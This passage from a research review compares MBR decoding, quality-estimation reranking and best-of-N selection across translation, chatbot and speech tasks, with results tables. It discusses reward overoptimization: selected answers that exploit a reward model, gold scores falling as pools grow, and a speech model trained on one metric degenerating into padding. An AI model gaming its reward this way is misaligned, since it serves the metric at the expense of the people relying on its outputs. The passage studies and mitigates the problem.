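The choice of utility may matter as much. The 2022 study used COMET, which takes the source as input. The newer study's closest counterpart, MBR decoding with COMET-22, did better than every other single-metric system in German and Chinese. Its penalties were 2.07 in German and 2.65 in Chinese, against 2.22 and 2.56 for greedy decoding. Neither difference was significant, so switching from MetricX to COMET-22 might remove most of the harm without producing a clear gain.

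The candidate pools also differed. For the news translations, Fernandes and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. They found that translations selected from unrestricted samples usually had worse automatic scores than beam search. Kovacs and colleagues used epsilon sampling, which can keep many more tokens when the model is unsure. Neither study had people rate the same rule with both kinds of pool, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

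Much of the apparent disagreement between studies of two-stage selection comes from how they filtered candidates. The 2022 system, which filtered with a tuned mix of metrics, significantly beat beam search on three of the four test sets. The 2024 MetricX-only system, which filtered with a single metric, matched greedy decoding. When the 2024 study used several metrics in the second stage, two-stage selection again beat the baseline. In both studies, systems that combined metrics did better than those that relied on one.

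The human ratings show no sign that unfamiliar text caused the failures. Kovacs and colleagues expected selection to do worst on the social media posts and speech transcripts in WMT 2023, because MetricX and XCOMET had seen little text like them. But in German, MBR decoding with MetricX did worst on news, where its penalty was 3.47, compared with 1.95 for greedy decoding. On speech transcripts it did slightly better than greedy decoding (3.37 against 3.59). These figures are rough because each subgroup is a fraction of 400 segments.

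### Newer systems and whole documents

A brief search found no human comparison of the three rules from 2025 or 2026, so the most recent direct evidence concerns Gemini 1.0 Pro, now an old model. If better models leave less to correct, as Kovacs and colleagues argue, selection by a single metric may do even worse today. Newer metrics could improve it, but without human ratings it is hard to say which effect is larger.

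Both studies also rated translations of sentences or short passages. Whole documents are a problem for MBR decoding because the COMET models accept at most 512 tokens of input and the version of MetricX in the 2024 study accepts at most 1,024. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) extends QE reranking to documents but has no human evaluation. According to the paper, human ratings would have made its metric scores more reliable and shown more clearly how much selection overfits them.

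## Whether the comparison holds with language-model judges and in other tasks

Two good translations of a sentence have nearly the same meaning and often share much of their wording, so good candidates raise one another's scores under MBR decoding. In other tasks, such as naming a new bakery, two good outputs may have nothing in common. If MBR decoding works only because good outputs resemble one another, it should lose its advantage in those tasks.

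Outside translation, choosing the candidate with the highest reference-free score is usually called best-of-N sampling. It's the same rule as QE reranking, except that the score comes from a language model acting as a judge or from a reward model, which is a network trained on human choices between pairs of answers.

### The same judge with and without other samples

*Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two rules on general chatbot requests. Five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters each generated 30 answers per request. The main judge was Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to grade answers from 1 to 5, with or without a reference answer. It graded each answer alone for best-of-N and with the other samples as references for MBR decoding.

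On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests, GPT-4o compared the chosen answers with answers from GPT-4. On average, best-of-N raised the length-adjusted win rate by 1.7 percentage points over greedy decoding, and MBR decoding raised it by 3.6. MBR decoding beat best-of-N for all five models, by 1.2 to 2.6 points.

The next table shows results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10. Each figure is the average change from greedy decoding over the five models.

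| Judge | Best-of-N | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| JudgeLM-7B | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| JudgeLM-33B | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | +0.06 | +0.41 |
| Starling-RM-7B (reward model) | +0.34 | Not possible |

MBR decoding scored higher in all 30 combinations of judge and answering model. The combinations share the same 80 conversations, so they are far from independent tests. Still, the result is more consistent than any result from the human ratings of translations.

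Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. Judges may grade less accurately without a reference, and averaging many grades may cancel some of a judge's mistakes. The experiment doesn't separate them, because MBR decoding used about 900 grades per request and best-of-N used 30. Prometheus also gives only whole-number grades, so several answers can easily tie for the top grade under best-of-N, while averages over 30 grades rarely tie. A fairer test would be to have the judge grade each answer 30 times without a reference and average the results.

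The last row of the table suggests that the scoring model matters as much as the selection rule. Best-of-N with Starling, which takes no reference but gives continuous scores, slightly outperformed MBR decoding with Prometheus-2-7B. The two models have similar overall accuracy on a standard test of reward models, though Starling does much better on the chat portion. MBR decoding with the largest judges still outperformed best-of-N with Starling.

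MBR decoding with ROUGE shows how much agreement contributes by itself, since ROUGE only counts shared words. It raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 1.3 points, not much less than best-of-N with Prometheus did. Some of this gain may come from sampling, because on two of the models, single randomly sampled answers scored 0.4 to 1.5 points above greedy decoding, depending on the sampling settings.

In another test, two Llama-3.1 models each picked the most representative of their own 30 answers, with instructions to ignore quality. This gained 2.4 points on average, compared with 4.9 for MBR decoding with Prometheus. Agreement therefore seems to help with chatbot answers too, but a judge's assessment of quality adds to the gain.

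All these scores depend on GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues report a human study that supported its judgments. To check whether their judges simply favored the same answers as GPT-4o, they also correlated the MBR scores of a question's candidates with GPT-4o's scores for them. The correlations were only 0.05 to 0.14, which makes strong interference less likely but also means that the judges were poor at predicting which answer GPT-4o would score highest.

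MBR decoding kept its advantage when its scores were used for training. Wu and colleagues trained two Llama-2 models for three rounds to prefer their highest-scoring answers over their lowest-scoring ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 5.2% to 8.9% when MBR decoding scored the answers, and to 6.4% when Prometheus graded each answer on its own. The 13-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 8.2% to 15.3% and 12.8%, respectively. Neither scoring method made the models collapse, as some translation models did when trained on a QE metric, but three rounds may be too few for rare exploits to appear.

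Running time is a bigger problem with a language-model judge than with COMET-22, because the judge reads both answers and writes an explanation before giving each grade. Even with only 12 candidates, judging took a disproportionate share of the total time.

### Language-model judges as utilities for translation

Pombal and colleagues ran a small test of language-model judges on Chinese–English translation, using Prometheus 2 and InstructScore as utilities for MBR decoding. They kept the translation model and pool size from their main test. Higher scores are better in every column. InstructScore's scores are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

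| Output | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Selecting with either judge greatly raised that judge's own score, but COMET and chrF fell below their values for greedy decoding. Each judge also rated the other's selections slightly higher than the greedy output. A researcher who selected with one judge and evaluated with the other would therefore have reported an improvement, even though COMET and chrF had fallen.

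Without human ratings, we can't tell which scores are right. COMET is probably more reliable here because it was trained on ratings of translations, while Prometheus is a general-purpose grader, but COMET makes errors too. The test also can't show which rule is better with such judges, because neither judge scored translations without a reference.

### Adding agreement to a reward model's score

Two-stage selection uses a reference-free score and agreement one after the other. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, instead add them together:

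$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \left[ \text{reward}(x, y) + \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{r \in C} u(y, r) \right]$$

With β = 0 this is best-of-N, and as β grows it approaches MBR decoding. The utility in the experiments is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of two answers, which measures how close they are in meaning without using the request. The second term therefore rewards an answer for being typical of what the model produces.

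Suppose an exploit has a reward of 5 and an average similarity of 0.4 to the pool, while an ordinary good answer has a reward of 4 and a similarity of 0.8. The ordinary answer wins once β exceeds 2.5, because the difference of 0.4 in similarity then outweighs the difference of 1 in reward. But the same β would reject an excellent and original answer with the same reward and similarity as the exploit.

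Jinnai and colleagues trained small reward models on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 human preferences and used them for best-of-N with increasing N. A larger "gold" reward model, trained on all 9,600 preferences, stood in for the true objective. As N grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then fell. When the selecting model had little training data, the decline began beyond 32 samples. One would expect this pattern if larger pools contain more exploits, and a rise in the selecting model's own score would hide the decline.

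Adding the similarity term helped most when the pool was large and the selecting model agreed poorly with the gold model. With 4,000 training preferences, the combined rule did about as well as plain best-of-N.

The main experiments used public reward models to select among up to 128 answers per request, and a different model, Eurus, as the gold model. The combined rule beat both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings. Its choices scored lower on the selecting reward model but higher on Eurus, as expected if the rule was rejecting answers that exploited the selecting model. In tests with other pairs of reward models, the rule gave little or no benefit when the selecting and gold models were closely related.

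Choosing β is the main practical difficulty. Jinnai and colleagues tuned it on separate requests using the gold scores. The best value ranged from 0.05 to 20 across datasets and reward models, and the reward models also use different scales. A real system would need human judgments to tune β. Ten requests were enough in their experiments, but they had gold scores for 128 answers to each request. They didn't have people rate the chosen answers.

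They also tried adding the log-probability of the answer instead of its similarity to the others, but this improved little on best-of-N. The tuned reranker of Fernandes and colleagues included a log-probability term, and may have succeeded because that term penalises odd translations. The newer result is weak evidence against that explanation, since chatbot answers are longer than translated sentences and vary much more in wording. Changing "I will" to "I'll" can alter an answer's probability a lot while hardly affecting its similarity to the others.

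### Speech recognition

Speech recognition is more like translation than chatbot requests are, and in one respect it suits selection by agreement better than translation does, because a recording usually has one correct transcript. In *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, Jinnai (2025) tested MBR decoding with BLEU as the utility, mostly on OpenAI's Whisper models. On clean recordings of English audiobooks, the largest Whisper model got 3.6% of words wrong with beam search, 3.1% with MBR decoding over four samples and 2.9% over 64. With loud background noise, the error rate fell from about 8% to 5.7%. On two models outside the Whisper family, MBR decoding with four or eight samples did slightly worse than greedy decoding.

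Jinnai also compared MBR decoding with two other ways to choose among the same 64 transcripts. NoRefER is a language model trained to rank transcripts, and ProGRes combines scores from a language model and the speech model. The last row gives the error rate of always picking the best of the 64 transcripts.

| Selection | English, words wrong | Japanese with noise, characters wrong |
|---|---|---|
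| Greedy decoding, no selection | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| NoRefER | 7.3% | 36.8% |
| ProGRes | 4.3% | 35.8% |
| MBR decoding | 3.3% | 29.1% |
| Best transcript in the pool | 1.3% | 14.9% |

This result is weaker evidence for agreement over reference-free scoring than it appears, because NoRefER doesn't use the audio. Like a QE metric that scores a translation without the source, it can detect odd sentences but not fluent ones that the speaker never said. ProGRes does use the audio through the speech model, but Jinnai had to run it with Llama 3 instead of the stronger GPT-4 that its developers preferred. Comparing agreement with a learned metric that checks the transcript against the audio would be a fairer test.

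In English, MBR decoding closed about 31% of the gap between greedy decoding and the best transcript in the pool, but in Japanese it closed only 9%. The pools therefore contained much better transcripts than the ones MBR decoding chose. Most samples may share some of the remaining errors, and Jinnai notes that MBR decoding can't correct errors that most samples share.

The clearest failure was on recordings of meetings, where the word error rate was 56.8% with MBR decoding and 38.0% with beam search. MBR decoding did much worse on utterances shorter than six words, many of them fillers like "yeah" and "hmm". Jinnai suggests that BLEU caused the problem, since it scores "yes" as no closer to "yeah" than any other word is. If so, the samples may have been similar enough for agreement to work, but BLEU couldn't measure the similarity.

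### Reference-free scores for synthetic speech

Evidence from speech synthesis concerns the other half of the comparison, the reliability of a score computed without a reference. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested such metrics on pairs of recordings of the same text. On older synthetic speech with audible defects, a metric called SCOREQ agreed with human listeners about which recording was better 90.9% of the time. On speech from four current commercial systems, it agreed 50.2% of the time, no better than chance and slightly worse than picking the longer recording, which agreed 52.4% of the time.

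The metrics could still detect defects. When Asonitis and colleagues added moderate noise to a clean recording, the metrics scored the original higher over 98% of the time. But they failed to rank two different clean recordings, which is hard for people too. When the researchers randomly split the 15 listeners for each commercial pair into halves, the majority choices of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time.

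This resembles Kovacs and colleagues' explanation of why selection helps newer translation models less. Such scores may still help filter out defective candidates.

Asonitis and colleagues then trained a speech model with each metric as its reward. The table gives the score from UTMOS, a metric that none of the rewards used, and a rating based on 300 comparisons by 30 listeners. Higher is better for both.

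| Reward in training | UTMOS | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.51 | 2098 ± 101 |
| SCOREQ | 1.26 | 1675 ± 115 |
| UTMOSv2 | 4.30 | 1915 ± 109 |
| Distill-MOS | 4.48 | 2115 ± 94 |
| Word errors, Distill-MOS and UTMOSv2 combined | 4.56 | 2125 ± 95 |

Training on SCOREQ raised the SCOREQ score close to its maximum while the speech degenerated into padding. The combined reward did no harm, which fits the translation results in favour of mixing metrics. But Distill-MOS alone did about as well, and the researchers excluded the scores that had collapsed when used alone. The mix also didn't clearly improve on the starting model. The experiment didn't test best-of-N or MBR decoding.

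### When good answers differ or correct ones are rare

The two-group example extends to a pool with many kinds of answer. If similarity is still 0.9 within a kind and 0.4 between kinds, with no bias, an answer whose kind makes up a share p of the pool has an average similarity of 0.4 + 0.5p. Suppose that 6 of 30 proposed bakery names are variations on one pun and the other 24 are all different. The puns average 0.50 and every other name about 0.42, so MBR decoding picks a pun even if all the other names are better.

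If all 30 names differ, they all average about 0.42 and agreement has no effect. The choice then depends on the part of the utility that comes from the candidate alone. With pure word overlap, that part is little more than noise. A judge that also reads the request can still prefer the better names, so MBR decoding becomes a form of best-of-N that takes more computation and can be exploited in the same ways.

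Whether agreement selects a rare correct answer depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 3 of 30 solutions to a mathematics problem are right. If the other 27 share one wrong answer, their average agreement score is 0.85 and the right ones lose with 0.45. If the 27 are all wrong in different ways, they average 0.42 and the right ones win, still with 0.45. Agreement can therefore work without a correct majority, as long as the correct group is larger than any group that shares an error. Best-of-N can succeed with a single correct solution if the judge scores it highest.

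That proviso is hard to meet. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, point out that without a reference, a judge must check facts from its own knowledge or with tools. Their method accepts a verdict only when the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold. They set the threshold on separate data to keep the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong below a chosen limit. They tested the method on factual questions, not on selection, but a selection system could similarly fall back on another rule when the judge is unsure.

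A reference can also mislead a judge. When Wu and colleagues used Llama 3 as the judge for MBR decoding, they described each pseudo-reference in the prompt as "the best possible answer provided by a human expert" and told the judge that a good answer should share its content and style. If most samples contain the same mistake, such a prompt encourages the judge to mark down the correct answer. The judge may also penalise good answers that take a different approach.

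In their results by type of request, MBR decoding with Prometheus improved on greedy decoding most in writing and recommendations, where good answers should differ most, and less in mathematics and coding. These results don't show the expected failure on open-ended tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the pool contains fewer good answers for reasoning tasks, which are also harder to judge. The breakdown compares MBR decoding only with greedy decoding, so best-of-N might show the same pattern. Some categories are also small, with only about 26 questions in mathematics.

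The samples also may not have been very diverse. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.3, which keeps a model close to its most probable answer, so even 30 short stories might have had the same plot. In a separate test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, both rules improved as the temperature rose to about 1.0, and above that both quickly got worse. Higher temperatures make answers worse as well as more varied, so this decline can't be attributed to a lack of agreement.

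Too little variety among the samples is also a problem. Jinnai tried MBR decoding with Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recogniser so confident in its predictions that random samples matched its greedy output. Raising the temperature enough to produce different transcripts badly damaged their quality, so no selection rule could have helped much.
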